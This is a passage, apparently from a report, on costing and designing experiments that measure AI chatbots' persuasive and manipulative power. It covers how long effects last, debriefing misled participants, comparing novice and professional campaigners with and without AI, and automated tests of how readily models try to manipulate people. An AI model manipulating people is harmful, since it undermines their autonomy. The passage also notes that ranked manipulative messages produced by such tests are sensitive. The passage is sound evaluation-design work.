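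Delayed effects cost more to measure. If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the largest chatbot experiment, detecting it takes about six times as many people (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25), and researchers have to pay them for a second survey. The $43,500 comparison would then cost over $270,000 before paying for the second survey, and the results would take at least a month.

Akbulut and colleagues told participants the truth at the end of each session, which could remove the effect that a later survey is meant to measure. Waiting a month to tell them would avoid this, but it would also be ethically worse, because people would stay misled for longer. Researchers can reduce this harm by using true but one-sided arguments. At the end of the second survey, they could tell a random half of participants who was behind the message, then ask everyone about the source and the issue again. This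 would show whether learning who was behind the message turns people against the source, the view, both or neither.

These tests would still not measure how much AI helps amateurs unless amateurs took part. Researchers could ask 100 novices and 100 professional campaigners to write messages about a minor local issue, with half of each group using the new model and half using no AI. Paying novices $20 an hour and professionals $100 an hour for three hours each would cost about $36,000. Showing each writer's messages to 100 people would add $100,000. Adding 50 novices who use a free, older model would bring the total to about $164,000 and show how much more the new model helps novices than one anyone can already use.

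A leading AI company could afford all of this, but might not want to wait for the results. OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. A developer could use those for minor updates and run tests with human participants when a model's abilities change substantially. It couldn't rely on automated tests alone, because they measure how readily a model tries to manipulate people, rather than how well it succeeds. The test with novices would also produce a collection of manipulative messages ranked by how well they worked, and the evaluators would have to keep it private.
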